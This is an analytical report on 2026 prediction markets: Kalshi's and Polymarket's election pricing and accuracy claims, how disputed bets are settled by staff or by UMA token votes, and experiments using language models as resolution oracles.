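- Polymarket claimed that deportations from Minnesota were projected to cost the state a seat in Congress. The Department of Homeland Security spread the post before Polymarket deleted it.
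- Polymarket reported that Iran's government had "lost control" of Tehran during a communications blackout, when outsiders could hardly check anything.
- Kalshi suggested that the United States and Denmark were in technical talks about buying Greenland. Denmark said the talks were about Arctic security, and Kalshi deleted the post.

A Kalshi spokesperson told Axios that the company rarely relied on inaccurate sources, and that three wrong posts among hundreds were different from making up news for fun. The comparison was fair as far as Kalshi's own record went. But people usually trust market prices because traders lose money when they are wrong, and that reasoning doesn't apply to the text posted above the price. Both exchanges also gave badges to outside accounts, including fake sports insiders who spread false stories. Kalshi said it revoked badges from accounts that promoted misinformation.

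### Election night

On the afternoon of the election, traders on Kalshi made Democrats strong favourites for the House and clear favourites for the Senate, according to *Kalshi’s midterm trading tops $1.4 billion* (Grigera Naón, 2026). The first prominent miss was in South Carolina, which Donald Trump had carried by 18 points. Both exchanges gave the Republican, Darline Graham, a 70 percent chance of winning, but she lost to the Democrat, Annie Andrews (Reuters, 2026, *Democrat Andrews’ South Carolina midterm victory defies prediction markets odds*).

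| Contest | Favourite on election day | Price | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of the House | Democrats | 93% | Democrats |
| Control of the Senate | Democrats | 73% | Democrats |
| Texas, Senate | James Talarico (D) | 71% | Talarico |
| Texas, governor | Greg Abbott (R) | 65% | Gina Hinojosa (D) |
| South Carolina, Senate | Darline Graham (R) | 70% | Annie Andrews (D) |

The chances that traders gave the underdogs in these five contests (7, 27, 29, 35 and 30 percent) add up to an expected 1.3 upsets. Two happened, which is no sign of bad pricing. But the Democrats won all five contests, two of them as underdogs. The errors were probably correlated, because a national swing that traders underestimated would affect every race at once.

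Prices moved quickly once counting began. By 8:55 p.m. Eastern time, traders firmly believed that Democrats would take the Senate, according to *Senate Basically a Done Deal, Prediction Markets Say* (Austin, 2026). Polls were due to stay open for another five minutes in El Paso, Texas, and for at least three more hours in Alaska. Democrats were about to gain a Senate seat in each state. After 2000, the television networks promised to wait for a state's polls to close before calling it, but that promise does not cover market odds. A network displaying live odds could therefore show viewers near certainty about a state that its own decision desk would not yet call.

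Crilly (2026) writes in *Four parties and a funeral* that Kalshi "called it early all evening" while established forecasters hesitated. Kalshi makes a similar claim about 2024, when its prices pointed to Trump hours before the press named him the winner. Koleman Strumpf, the economist who had tested the Iowa market, recalled phoning his parents at 8:30 on election night to tell them Trump had won, and AP declared Trump the winner at 5:34 the next morning.

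Strumpf was right, and nine hours is a long lead, but relying on an early price carries a much higher risk of error than waiting for a race call. AP declared winners in nearly 7,000 races in 2024 with 99.9 percent accuracy, according to a joint announcement by AP and Kalshi, which implies about seven mistakes. If somebody had called each of those races at a well-calibrated price of 95 cents, about 350 calls would have been wrong. Decision desks could also call races sooner if they accepted one error in twenty.

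The day after the midterms, Kalshi's chief executive, Tarek Mansour, wrote on X, "Last night, the power to decide what America sees changed hands." He contrasted the "everyday man" who trades on the markets with "elites" who live in a bubble. The forecaster Nate Silver replied, "Give me a break." *Nate Silver Brawls With Kalshi CEO Over Who Deserves Credit* (Boniello, 2026) describes a dispute over who deserves credit for the forecast. In *Kalshi's Curious Credit Grab* (LoGiurato, 2026), other forecasters said that Kalshi was selling a record that largely belonged to other people.

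They had a reasonable point, since traders can read every published poll and forecast before they bet. But Silver is not a neutral judge, because he sells forecasts and in 2024 became an adviser to Polymarket, Kalshi's main competitor. The available accuracy figures partly show whether traders added anything of their own.

### How accurate were the prices?

After the election, a person familiar with the matter told Reuters that Polymarket's election forecasts had been about 98 percent accurate. In *Put your money where your mouth is*, a Fox News opinion piece, Burguiere (2026) gives the same figure for Kalshi's record in the federal races it tracked. The figure is less impressive than it sounds, because most congressional seats are safe for one party and anyone who follows politics can predict who will win them.

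About 470 seats were up for election, so a 98 percent success rate would mean about nine misses. The table compares that record with naming the obvious winner in every safe seat and tossing a coin in the rest. The comparison assumes all nine misses were in competitive seats.

| Competitive seats | Overall success of the coin-tosser | Markets' success in competitive seats |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 89% | 91% |
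| 70 | 93% | 87% |
| 40 | 96% | 78% |
| 20 | 98% | 55% |

If only 20 seats were competitive, someone who called the safe seats correctly and tossed a coin for the rest would match the markets' 98 percent record. The number of competitive seats was surely higher in 2026, since Democrats took nine Senate seats from Republicans and predicting that each party would hold its seats would have failed badly. The markets' record was therefore probably good, though much less remarkable than it sounds. How good it was also depends on when the prices were taken, because the winner becomes easier to predict as votes are counted.

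Counting how often the favourite won doesn't measure how confident traders were, because a winner priced at 51 cents counts the same as one priced at 99 cents. A better method squares the gap between the price and the outcome, counting a win as 1 and a loss as 0, so lower scores are better. Talarico won at 71 percent, which scores (1 − 0.71)², or 0.08, and Graham lost at 70 percent, which scores 0.70², or 0.49. The five contests in the earlier table average 0.21, compared with 0.25 for someone who said 50 percent every time. Those five attracted attention because they were important or surprising, so they are a harsher test than the full list would be.

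Fan and colleagues found a related flaw in Polymarket's general claims of accuracy. The exchange reported in 2025 that its prices were on the right side of 50 percent in 90.4 percent of markets a month before resolution. But 74 percent of its settled Yes/No markets resolved No, so always predicting No would look fairly accurate. The researchers preferred to measure recall, the share of events that traders had given at least a 50 percent chance, counting only events that happened. A day before the first news report, recall was 56 percent for 208 sudden geopolitical events and 100 percent for 51 scheduled central-bank decisions. The sample excluded elections, which also have known dates but are usually harder to predict than central-bank decisions.

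The New York Times found that prediction markets did no better than publicly available statistical forecasts for most of the midterm campaign, according to the extract in Political Wire's *How Accurate Were the Prediction Markets?* (2026). The markets outperformed the forecasts near election day, as the polls and forecasts became stale. Williams (2026) similarly reports in *Prediction markets vs. polls* that the markets were better than late polls at picking the winners of several key races.

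Both findings fit Silver's complaint fairly well. For months, trading added no measurable accuracy to published forecasts. It did in the last days before the vote, which matters to anyone who wants an estimate then. Part of that advantage comes from continuous trading, which lets prices reflect news that arrives after the last poll.

Outside the midterms, the markets had a bad run in 2026:

- In August, traders gave Francesca Hong about a 95 percent chance in Wisconsin's Democratic primary for governor. David Crowley beat her by less than half a percentage point.
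- In October, they gave Flávio Bolsonaro roughly 80 percent in Brazil's presidential runoff, which he lost to Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva.
- In Serbia too, a long shot won an election whose favourite had seemed secure, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Political Wire's *Prediction Markets Keep Whiffing On Elections* (2026).

After the Wisconsin result, Kalshi's co-founder Luana Lopes Lara wrote that "5% is not 0%" (Fortune, 2026). That is true, but a forecaster could say the same after any miss, so the only fair test is to collect all the contracts that traded at 95 cents and check whether about one in twenty lost. Polymarket deleted a post celebrating Hong's odds once she had lost.

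### The Alaska Senate race

Alaska's Senate race, in which Democrat Mary Peltola challenged Republican Senator Dan Sullivan, was called two weeks after election day. Kalshi's traders gave Peltola a 54 percent chance of winning in August and 75 percent in mid-October. Hanson (2026) reported in *Bettors wager on when AP will call Alaska Senate race* that on 16 November, thirteen days after the vote, a contract that paid $1 if the Democrats won the seat cost 99.9 cents, and AP had still not called the race.

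Alaska uses ranked-choice voting. A candidate with more than half of the first-choice votes wins outright. Otherwise, officials eliminate the last-place candidate and move that candidate's ballots to the voters' next choices, repeating the step if necessary. Peltola had 140,637 first-choice votes, or 49.94 percent, about 170 short of a majority of the ballots counted so far. Sullivan had 129,424.

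The formula for a late count shows that Sullivan had little chance. Peltola's share implies that officials had counted about 281,600 ballots. AP estimated that this was 97 percent of the total, which left about 8,700. Roughly 11,550 of the counted ballots ranked another candidate first and might move to Peltola or Sullivan in later rounds. To make up 11,213 votes from these roughly 20,250 ballots, Sullivan needed 1/2 + 11,213/(2 × 20,250), or about 78 percent of them.

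That was slightly less absurd than it looks because a retired teacher called Daniel J. Sullivan Jr. was also on the ballot and finished with 4,765 votes. If all his supporters had ranked the senator next, the senator would have needed about 71 percent of the rest. This was very unlikely, which explains the price, but it was not impossible, and AP waits to call a race until the trailing candidate has no path to victory.

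AP called the race for Peltola at 10:19 p.m. Eastern time on 17 November, about 27 hours after Hanson's figures, with an estimated 99 percent of the vote counted. By then she had passed 50 percent, according to *Mary Peltola wins Alaska Senate race* (Hanson 2026). The state certified the result on 23 November, two days ahead of its target. The final count was 144,486 to 131,965.

The teacher's candidacy had also led to a lawsuit. Republicans accused Democrats of recruiting him to confuse voters, which Peltola's campaign denied. On 22 October the Justice Department asked a federal court to block certification if the senator lost by fewer votes than his namesake received. Judge Sharon Gleason dismissed the case on 1 November, partly because the federal government lacked standing, and the department appealed. Peltola's final lead of 12,521 was more than twice the namesake's vote, so that situation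 never arose. *Mary Peltola's Alaska senate election result Is certified* (Gooding, 2026) reported on 24 November that the department had dropped its attempt to block certification. State and federal criminal investigations were continuing, and Sullivan had not conceded.

The 99.9-cent price was right. Under its basic terms, the contract pays according to the party of the senator who is sworn in, so a lawsuit against certification should matter as much as the vote count. With an appeal still pending, the price left a one-in-a-thousand chance for all legal and political obstacles combined. Traders could worry less about the courts because Kalshi had given them another way to get paid.

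### Race calls that settle bets

Kalshi's election contracts originally paid only after certification or a swearing-in, which could be months after the vote. Traders wanted their money sooner. In October 2025 the exchange informed its federal regulator of a change, set out in Kalshi's *CFTC Emergency Rule Filing Regarding the Determination of Election Contracts* (2025). It may now settle a contract on an American election early if three conditions hold:

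- At least four of eight named news organisations have declared the same winner. The eight are AP, The New York Times, Decision Desk HQ, CNN, Fox News, NBC, CBS and ABC.
- None of the eight has declared a different winner.
- Forty-eight hours have passed without a retraction by any organisation that made the call.

The filing refers to waiting for "potentially redundant official thresholds." The rule lets race calls trigger payouts, a legal effect they never had under election law. A court or recount could still change the result after the exchange has paid traders who bet on the candidate first called the winner.

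The waiting period would have prevented a payout on a false call in Florida in 2000. At least four major news organisations made each of that night's two false calls, but the networks withdrew both within hours. In Arizona in 2020, the calls by Fox and AP alone could not have triggered a payout.

The requirement for four sources offers less protection than it appears to. In October 2025 AP announced that it would supply election results to ABC, CBS, CNN and NBC, which had used Edison Research's count in 2024, and Fox was already an AP customer. At least six of Kalshi's eight organisations therefore have access to the same vote count, and much of the separation that developed after 2000 has gone. Kalshi counts a network and its local stations as one source, but its rule does not require four different vote counts. Separate desks can still catch one another's errors of judgment, but they are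 much less likely to catch an error in AP's figures.

AP also supplies its vote counts and race calls to Kalshi under an agreement announced in March 2026. Traders can use those counts to set prices, CNN can show the prices to its viewers, and a call by CNN's own decision desk can help settle the contracts. A viewer who sees a price of 99 cents and then a race call may take them for two independent confirmations. But both can rest on AP's count, and the price partly reflects what traders expect the decision desks to announce. An analyst on a decision desk could make the same mistake. After the 2000 election, ABC promised to keep its analysts away from other networks' broadcasts, and a similar precaution would now have to cover the odds on a network's own screen.

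Kalshi offered a bet on when AP would call Alaska. At 7 p.m. on Monday, 16 November, traders put the chance of a call by the end of that day at 11.6 percent, by the end of Tuesday at 38.6 percent and by the end of Wednesday at 79 percent. These prices implied a 27 percent chance of a call on Tuesday, the day AP made it. A week earlier, traders had put the chance of a call before 14 November at about 67 percent, but AP had not called Alaska by then.

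Traders predicted the winner far better than they predicted when AP would call the race. Fan and colleagues found the same pattern in Polymarket's contracts on conflicts, where only about an eighth of the information in prices concerned timing. The Alaska timing contract drew about $50,000 in trades, compared with more than $65 million for the race itself. Its rules used the time AP published its call, even if AP had decided earlier, so anyone who learned of the decision before publication could have made an almost certain profit. Hanson found no sign of improper trading in the public record.

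## How prediction markets settle disputed questions

A prediction market can pay out only after someone or something has decided what happened. Traders call this decider the oracle, and it can be a person, a committee, a voting system or a computer program. Kalshi can settle bets on American elections from news organisations' race calls, but those organisations don't make official calls on whether a peace deal is permanent or whether a jacket and trousers count as a suit.

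Kalshi and Polymarket settle questions in nearly opposite ways. Kalshi's own staff apply the exchange's published rules. Polymarket accepts an answer from an outsider unless somebody objects, and sends persistent disputes to a vote among holders of a digital token.

### Staff at Kalshi, token holders at Polymarket

Kalshi's rules for each contract name the sources used to settle it, such as a statistics agency or a sports league. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, a Yale thesis (Kota, 2026), describes an internal team that checks these sources and an Outcome Review Committee that handles ambiguous cases. This process is quick, and customers who object know whom to complain to or sue. But customers have to trust one company to both write and interpret the rules.

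In 2022, Polymarket began using an outside service called UMA to resolve its markets. UMA runs on blockchains, which are public ledgers that many computers maintain together, and owners of its token (also called UMA) can vote on disputes. Chepkova (2026), in *Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions*, notes that the arrangement helped Polymarket argue that it was a decentralised offshore platform outside the US regulator's jurisdiction.

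Polymarket's documentation, as it stood in late November 2026, sets out these steps:

| Step | Time allowed | Money at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody proposes an outcome | none fixed | a bond, typically $750 |
| Anyone may dispute it | 2 hours | an equal bond |
| After a first dispute, somebody makes a second proposal, which anyone may dispute | 2 hours | the same bonds |
| After a second dispute, people submit evidence and argue | 24 to 48 hours | none |
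| Token holders vote | about 48 hours | part of the voter's stake |

If nobody disputes a proposal within two hours, it becomes final. A market that goes to a vote takes four to six days to settle. Proposers who give a wrong answer, or answer too early, lose their whole bond.

Disputes are rare. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I*, counted 159,447 proposals and 1,604 disputes in Polymarket's blockchain records, or about one dispute per hundred proposals. Webull reports that, according to Polymarket, 0.2 percent of its contracts lead to a UMA vote. In the great majority of cases, then, the oracle accepts one proposer's answer because nobody objects.

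That works for a football score, which thousands of people know, but it is riskier in an obscure market. Suppose a false answer would win the proposer $20,000 in bets if nobody notices and lose them $750 if someone does. Proposing it is profitable on average if the chance that nobody notices is above 3.6 percent (750/20,750).

Disputed markets are large and increasingly numerous. In *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026) found that markets with at least one dispute had attracted $972 million in trades by October 2025. In *The mysterious crypto judges who settle Polymarket disputes*, Osipovich and Kessler (2026) reported that there had been more than 1,150 disputes in 2026 by mid-May, already more than in all of 2025.

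### Fewer people may propose

Until 2025, anyone who posted the bond could propose an outcome. People often proposed too soon because UMA opens its request for an answer when a market is created, sometimes months before the event. *UMIP-189* (Poettcker, 2025) proposed a version of the oracle that Polymarket could manage itself. Since September 2025, Polymarket has been able to restrict proposals in a market to a list of approved addresses, but anyone can still dispute a proposed outcome.

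To qualify for the whitelist, an address needs at least five proposals in the past six months and an accuracy above 95 percent, according to UMA's *Default Proposer Whitelist*. Accuracy means agreement with UMA's final answers, so an address gets no credit for a correct proposal if the voters got the answer wrong. Risk Labs, the company behind UMA, manages the list at its own discretion.

UMA's *Managed Proposers Update* (2025) reports 177 approved addresses and says that incorrect proposals fell by 59 percent and disputes by 68 percent in the first month. The company made this comparison itself, using two short periods, and the mix of markets may have changed between them. Still, the declines are large, and the right to dispute did not change, so better proposals are the most likely explanation. The list of approved addresses does not help settle questions on which careful people disagree.

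Two other changes affect how much the oracle has to interpret. Polymarket now settles markets on whether an asset's price will go up or down using average prices from Chainlink, a data service, so these markets no longer need proposers. Since May 2025, UMA has also shown voters the clarifications that Polymarket issues when a market's rules prove unclear.

### Paying voters to match the majority

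To vote, token holders must lock, or "stake", their tokens in UMA's system. Each vote counts in proportion to the stake. UMA explains that voters submit a scrambled version of their answer during the first 24 hours and reveal it during the next 24, so nobody can copy the votes already cast. An answer wins only if holders of 65 percent of all staked tokens back it. Otherwise the question moves to another round.

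Stakers earn a steady reward however they vote. UMA's *DVM 2.0* describes the system introduced in 2023, which also fines them for voting wrongly or not at all. At launch the fine was 0.1 percent of the stake per question, and UMA divides the fines among those who voted correctly. UMA can only count a vote as correct if it matches the winning answer, because it has no other record of the truth.

Let *q* be the probability that Yes wins, *g* a voter's gain from backing the winner, and *L* the fine for backing the loser. Suppose that the gain is the same on either side and that the voter is too small to affect the result. The expected payoffs are

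Yes: *qg* − (1 − *q*)*L*

No: (1 − *q*)*g* − *qL*

Subtracting the second from the first leaves (2*q* − 1)(*g* + *L*), which is positive whenever *q* is above one half. A voter who cares only about this payment should therefore vote Yes whenever Yes is more likely to win. Because the truth is not in the formula, it matters only if the voter expects it to sway the other voters.

UMA's designers are counting on voters to converge on the true answer. The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that people who cannot communicate often coordinate on the answer that seems most obvious to all of them. If a match ended 2–1, the obvious answer to "Who won?" is the true one, and anyone planning to lie would have to expect most other voters to tell the same lie. The scheme is sound for questions like this, but few of them reach a second dispute.

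When a question is ambiguous, voters have to look elsewhere for signs of how others will vote. They can find them in UMA's public chat channels, where people argue for an answer before the vote. Votes are secret at first, but large token holders can still share their opinions publicly.

Polymarket's clarifications are another signal. In March 2026, two weeks into the Iran war, reporters asked Donald Trump whether he had spoken to China's president, Xi Jinping, about the conflict, and he answered, "I have." Traders bet about $12 million on whether the two men would talk that month, Devor (2026) reports in Barron's. At the end of the month, Polymarket declared that there was no "consensus of credible reporting" that they had. Polymarket has no vote in UMA's system, but a voter who reads such a statement knows that every other voter has read it too.

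### Voters who have placed bets

The payoffs change if a voter also owns contracts in the disputed market. For example, a voter might have staked 1,000,000 UMA tokens, assumed for simplicity to be worth $1 each, and think Yes has a 90 percent chance of winning. At the launch rate, voting for the losing side costs this voter $1,000. Voting for the winning side earns about $100 if about 9 percent of all staked tokens are on the losing side.

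| Vote | If Yes wins (90%) | If No wins (10%) | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | +$100 | −$1,000 | −$10 |
| No | −$1,000 | +$100 | −$890 |

Voting No has an expected value $880 lower than voting Yes. Suppose the voter also holds 200,000 No contracts. The voter's staked tokens, about a twentieth of all those staked in May 2026, can affect the result. If voting No raises the chance of a No victory from 10 to 15 percent, the contracts gain $10,000 in expected value, while the expected loss on the vote is about $825. Voting No is then more profitable, even if the right answer is plainly Yes. An increase of less than half a percentage point in the chance of a No victory would be enough to make it so.

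Blockchain records are public, so journalists have been able to check how often voters have bets on the disputes they decide. The Wall Street Journal linked at least 60 percent of active UMA voters to Polymarket accounts, according to Chepkova's summary, and found that roughly one dispute in five had at least one voter with a direct stake in the outcome. Devor found a much higher rate, with some voters holding live bets in 36 of 50 sampled votes. Those voters always voted for the side they had backed. The two analyses probably covered different sets of disputes, and both may miss people who bet and vote from separate, unlinked accounts.

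Devor's finding is also what one would expect from honest voters. Somebody who reads the rules and concludes that No is right may buy No contracts and then vote No for the same reason. To tell honest votes from votes cast to protect a bet, a researcher would need cases where the evidence turned against a voter's bet after the voter had placed it.

A prominent voter known as Scout admitted to voting regularly on contracts he owned, and told the Journal that the only alternative was "morons with no conflict of interest." Traders do have a reason to study a market's rules closely that strangers lack, but UMA could pay informed, disinterested people to do the work, as courts and arbitration panels do. UMA.rocks, a group Scout belonged to, removed him over allegations of market manipulation.

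Voting is also highly concentrated. In most disputes, the ten largest accounts cast more than half of the votes, by the Journal's count. Betmoar's *UMA Disputed Markets Dashboard* showed that partway through one round in May 2026, 22 of the 362 voters held 94.6 percent of the tokens committed. The banks and investment firms that ruled on Greece's default in 2012 had conflicts of interest too, but each had one vote and voted under its own name.

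### What it would cost to corrupt a vote

According to UMA's older documentation, the system is safe as long as buying 51 percent of the tokens would cost more than an attacker could earn by corrupting a vote. If necessary, UMA proposed to raise the token's price by charging fees and using the money to buy tokens.

In May 2026, holders had staked 19.7 million tokens, so 65 percent agreement required 12.8 million. An attacker who bought unstaked tokens would need 36.6 million, the solution to *x* = 0.65(19.7 + *x*), because staking them would also raise the total. At the illustrative price of $1, they would cost $36.6 million, more than almost any single bet could return.

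The sum overstates the attacker's cost. An attacker who can sell the tokens afterwards loses only as much as their price drops in the meantime. The same tokens also vote on every disputed market, so a buyer could profit from several at once. The largest holders do not need to buy any tokens. A group with far less than 65 percent of the stake can still do damage, because 35 percent is enough to stop any answer from winning. UMA's rules at launch allowed a question to be deleted after it had failed in four rounds.

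The possible fall in the token's price still deters corrupt voting better than the fine does. If an outrageous ruling cut the price by 20 percent, the voter in the example would lose $200,000, as much as the whole bet could pay. But this deterrent depends on outsiders recognising a false ruling. If the question is ambiguous, they cannot tell a corrupt vote from an honest reading of the rules, and the price may hardly move.

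A 2026 lawsuit alleges that Polymarket's way of determining the truth is open to manipulation, as Vigna (2026) reports in *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines*.

### Zelenskyy's suit

Since Russia's invasion in 2022, Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, had usually worn military-style clothes. Polymarket offered a contract on whether he would wear a suit between 22 May and 30 June 2025. In June he went to a NATO summit in a dark jacket, a shirt and trousers. Many news outlets called the outfit a suit. Others pointed out that he wore no tie, or said that the jacket and trousers were not a matching set.

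Somebody proposed Yes as the answer, and somebody else disputed it. People then proposed and disputed both answers until the question went to UMA's voters, who chose No. The Defiant puts the total traded at $237 million. Traders accused large token holders of deciding the vote to benefit their own bets, but UMA's co-founder, Hart Lambur, denied this.

Everybody had seen the photographs, so the facts were not in doubt. The dispute was over the meaning of the word "suit" and of the contract, which relied on a consensus of credible reporting. A defender of the ruling can say that there was no consensus because reporters disagreed. The traders reply that numerous outlets had explicitly called the outfit a suit and hardly any had reported the opposite. On the ordinary meaning of the words, the traders had the better case. But under a rule that requires consensus, a loud dispute counts as evidence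 for No, so people who hold No contracts have a reason to start one.

The vote was not necessarily corrupt. DL News had earlier quoted Lambur as saying that voters treat people with large positions in ambiguous markets "with suspicion." Honest voters would also have voted No once most of them expected the others to do so, because they were paid for matching the majority.

A year later, in June 2026, the same kind of problem stalled a larger market, a $345 million bet on a peace deal with Iran. The contract required "permanent" peace, but the two sides had reached only an interim agreement, according to Dina (2026) in *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*.

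### Venezuela's presidential election

Unlike the suit market, Venezuela's election of 28 July 2024 had an official process behind it, but few independent observers trusted that process. The National Electoral Council declared that President Nicolás Maduro had won with about 51 percent of the vote, but did not publish results for individual polling stations. The opposition had collected printed tally sheets from more than four fifths of the voting machines and put them online. The sheets showed its candidate, Edmundo González, winning by roughly two to one.

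Polymarket's contract on Venezuela's 2024 presidential election named official information from Venezuela as the primary source, but a consensus of credible reporting would also suffice. Traders who had bet on Maduro thought the official information settled the matter, because the electoral council had declared him the winner. Those who had bet on González relied on the credible reporting. UMA's voters resolved the market for González. Venezuela's supreme court upheld Maduro's victory, and he began a new term in January 2025.

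The resolution was very probably right about who received more votes. Anyone could inspect the tally sheets, while the council never produced the figures that might have refuted them. The resolution is harder to defend as a reading of the contract. "Primary" ought to mean that the official source prevails when the two conflict, and the wording made no exception for an official source that lies. A trader who bet on Maduro because Maduro controlled the council predicted the announcement correctly and still lost.

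The two rulings are also hard to reconcile. In the Venezuela market, UMA's voters let news reports and other outside evidence override an explicit official announcement. In the suit market, they found that a large number of news reports did not amount to a consensus. Someone who had studied the first ruling to learn how UMA applies its rules would have had little reason to expect the second.

### The death carveout

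Nobody doubted what had happened in Kalshi's most bitter dispute of 2026. The exchange had a market on whether Ali Khamenei would stop being Iran's supreme leader by certain dates. An air strike killed him on 28 February, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran. Holders of Yes contracts expected a dollar for each.

Holders of Yes contracts on Khamenei leaving office did not get a dollar per contract, because the contract had an exception for death, which became known as the death carveout. If Khamenei left office by dying, Kalshi would settle the contracts at the last price before his death. If that price were 40 cents, for example, each Yes contract would pay 40 cents instead of a dollar, and each No contract would pay 60 cents instead of nothing. The exchange said it did not want customers to profit from a death. American regulations also restrict contracts that involve war or assassination.

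Customers sued in federal court in March. They argued that Kalshi had not displayed the exception clearly enough, and that death was the most likely way for an 86-year-old man to leave a post he held for life, especially with American forces gathering nearby. Kalshi replied that the exception had always been in its rules, and it refunded the trading fees.

Unless Kalshi or an affiliate owned No contracts, the exchange had little to gain directly from the exception, because the money that Yes holders missed went to No holders. The complaint about disclosure is stronger. A customer who bets on whether a leader will be "out" and then watches him die will naturally think the answer is Yes, and the question on the screen is misleading even if the full rules contain a lawful exception.

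The carveout also used a forecast to settle the market. Traders' last estimate of the chance that Khamenei would leave office determined the payout, even though he had already left it. The rule made the exact time of death something to argue over, because prices were moving fast during the strikes and that time determined which price was the last.

Kalshi's and Polymarket's designs failed in different ways here. Kalshi, a single company, applied a written exception consistently and had to defend doing so in court. The UMA voters who settle Polymarket's disputes had more freedom to follow the evidence, as they did in the Venezuela case, but nobody could make them do so in the next one.

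### Language models as oracles

One critic of UMA, quoted by The Defiant, wanted "deterministic settlement," in which a program fixes the outcome and nobody votes. A program can easily do this for the price of bitcoin, but not for whether an outfit counts as a suit. A large language model, an AI system trained on text, might settle such questions. It owns no contracts, and it can read a contract's rules, search for news and return an answer within minutes.

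In 2025 Chainlink Labs tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on 1,660 settled Polymarket questions. The model matched the recorded outcome in 89.3 percent of cases overall and 99.7 percent of those about sports. These figures are now mainly of historical interest. The questions came from heavily traded markets, and most were probably never disputed. Kota also points out that the model's training data may have included some of the answers.

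Wen and colleagues tested five models on 259 Polymarket questions that had been disputed at least once and had since been resolved. Each model searched the web, with instructions to use only information from before the decision, and applied the market's rules. Each answered every question three times, and the researchers used its majority answer.

| Model | Agreement with the final resolution | Same answer all three times |
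|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 89.6% | 87.6% |
| Qwen Max | 89.2% | 96.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.0% | 95.8% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 64.1% |
| GPT-4o search preview | 71.4% | 86.1% |

The best model disagreed with the final result on 27 questions. This is a good score for disputed questions, but some of them were easy. A first dispute only leads to a second proposal, and token holders vote only if someone disputes that one too. Many of these questions may have entered the sample because somebody proposed the right answer a day too early. The score on questions that went to a vote could be much lower. Instructing a model to ignore later information is also a weaker safeguard than filtering that information out.

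The researchers then tested whether four models could predict disputes from a market's rules alone, using equal numbers of disputed and undisputed markets. Claude did best, with 57 percent correct, where guessing would give 50. GPT-4o was right only 40 percent of the time, so reversing its answers would have given 60 percent, a higher score than any model in the test. With more than 1,000 questions, chance does not explain a score that far below half. The wording of the rules evidently held some information about disputes, which GPT-4o misinterpreted. This casts doubt on Wen and colleagues' conclusion that disputes arise mainly from events and that the wording gives little warning of them.

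### Do several models do better than one?

Consulting several models is an obvious remedy for the mistakes of a single one. Kota gave 1,189 settled Kalshi questions to DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3 and an OpenAI model (identified as GPT-5 Nano in the thesis's methods and GPT-4o in its results). For each question, all three received the same search results, at most ten, filtered by date. In one design the models answered separately and a vote decided, while in the other they read one another's reasoning and could change their answers before the vote.

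| System | Agreement with Kalshi's resolution |
|---|---|
| Best single model | 82.4% |
| Majority vote of three | 82.9% |
| Vote weighted by the models' stated confidence | 83.4% |
| Vote after debate | 76.1% |

Always answering No would have scored 59 percent. Voting barely improved on the best model because the models were often wrong on the same questions. If three models were each right 82 percent of the time and erred independently, their majority would be right about 91 percent of the time. But the correlation between any two of these models' errors was between 0.53 and 0.69, and Llama was also wrong on 77 percent of the questions DeepSeek got wrong.

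Some of the overlap came from the shared search results, the same kind of common-source error that misled the television networks in 2000. One question was whether the S&P 500 share index would rise above a certain level in 2025. It did, but the search returned only forecasts from 2023 and 2024, and all three models answered No. In other cases the models had the evidence but were all excessively cautious. They calculated correctly that a budget bill would cut more than $800 billion from Medicaid, the American health programme for people on low incomes, but answered No because no article confirmed that the bill had become law.

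Kota blames the poor result of the debate on confident models that talked others out of correct answers, but this happened too rarely to explain it. The models changed 88 individual answers, 45 for the worse and 43 for the better, a net loss of two, while the final vote was wrong on about 80 more questions than in the first design. Most of the gap must have opened before the debate began. When all three models agreed at the outset, they were right 80 percent of the time in the debate design and 88 percent in the other. A difference in the instructions or between runs of the models is a more plausible cause, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether debate helps.

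The most useful finding is that the models' agreement and confidence can help show which questions to leave to people. When the three models split two to one, the majority was right only 58 percent of the time. When they agreed and their average stated confidence was high, they matched Kalshi on 97.9 percent of 563 questions, with about 12 errors. An exchange could let the models settle these questions, about half the total, and give the rest to its staff. However, Kota chose the confidence threshold using the same questions used to test it, so a new set would probably produce more errors.

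Results also varied widely by subject. The weighted vote agreed with Kalshi on 93 percent of sports questions and 79 percent of political ones, but only 58 percent of those about companies. The models in both studies are well behind the best available in late 2026. Newer ones would surely make fewer reasoning mistakes, but better reasoning alone would not have supplied the missing share prices.

### Agreement with the oracle and agreement with the facts

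Both studies use the market's own resolution as the correct answer, a limitation that a better model cannot remove. Wen and colleagues scored answers against UMA's resolutions, and Kota scored them against Kalshi's. Under UMA's resolutions, a model would lose a point for saying that Zelenskyy had worn a suit and would gain one if it had learned to imitate UMA's voters.

A model that usually agrees with UMA can be either more or less accurate than UMA's voters. Suppose that UMA is right about the facts in 90 percent of disputed cases and that a model agrees with UMA in 90 percent of them. The model is right in only 80 percent of cases if every disagreement falls on a question that UMA got right, but in all of them if every disagreement falls on one of UMA's mistakes.

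High agreement can also come from copying. A model that searches the web during a dispute may find articles about how the vote is likely to go, or the market's current price, which reflects what traders expect the oracle to decide. Kota reports that UMA's experimental bot, OOTruthBot, checks its answers against live Polymarket prices. This is a sensible way to catch blunders, but it makes the bot's agreement with the market weak evidence that either is right.

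A fairer test would need a separate set of answers. For a sample of questions, people who had no bets and had not seen the resolution could judge separately what happened and what the contract required. Researchers could then score Kalshi, UMA's voters and the models against those answers. The judges would probably disagree on some questions, such as the one about the suit, and the share of such questions would limit how accurate any oracle could be.

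## Pressure on the sources that settle bets

An oracle can settle a bet only from what an outside source has published, so a trader can win by changing what that source publishes instead of predicting the event. A contract on when AP will call a race is openly a bet on what a source will do. The wording of contracts about battles, missiles and the weather can make them the same kind of bet.

### The map of Myrnohrad

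The Institute for the Study of War (ISW), a think tank in Washington, publishes an interactive map of the front in Ukraine. In November 2025, traders could bet on Polymarket's *Will Russia capture Myrnohrad by November 15?*, which concerned a town in eastern Ukraine. Under the market's rules, Yes won if ISW's map showed any part of one street intersection in red by 11:59 p.m. Eastern time on November 15, even if Russia then lost the intersection. A rival map, DeepStateMap, counted only if ISW's became unavailable.

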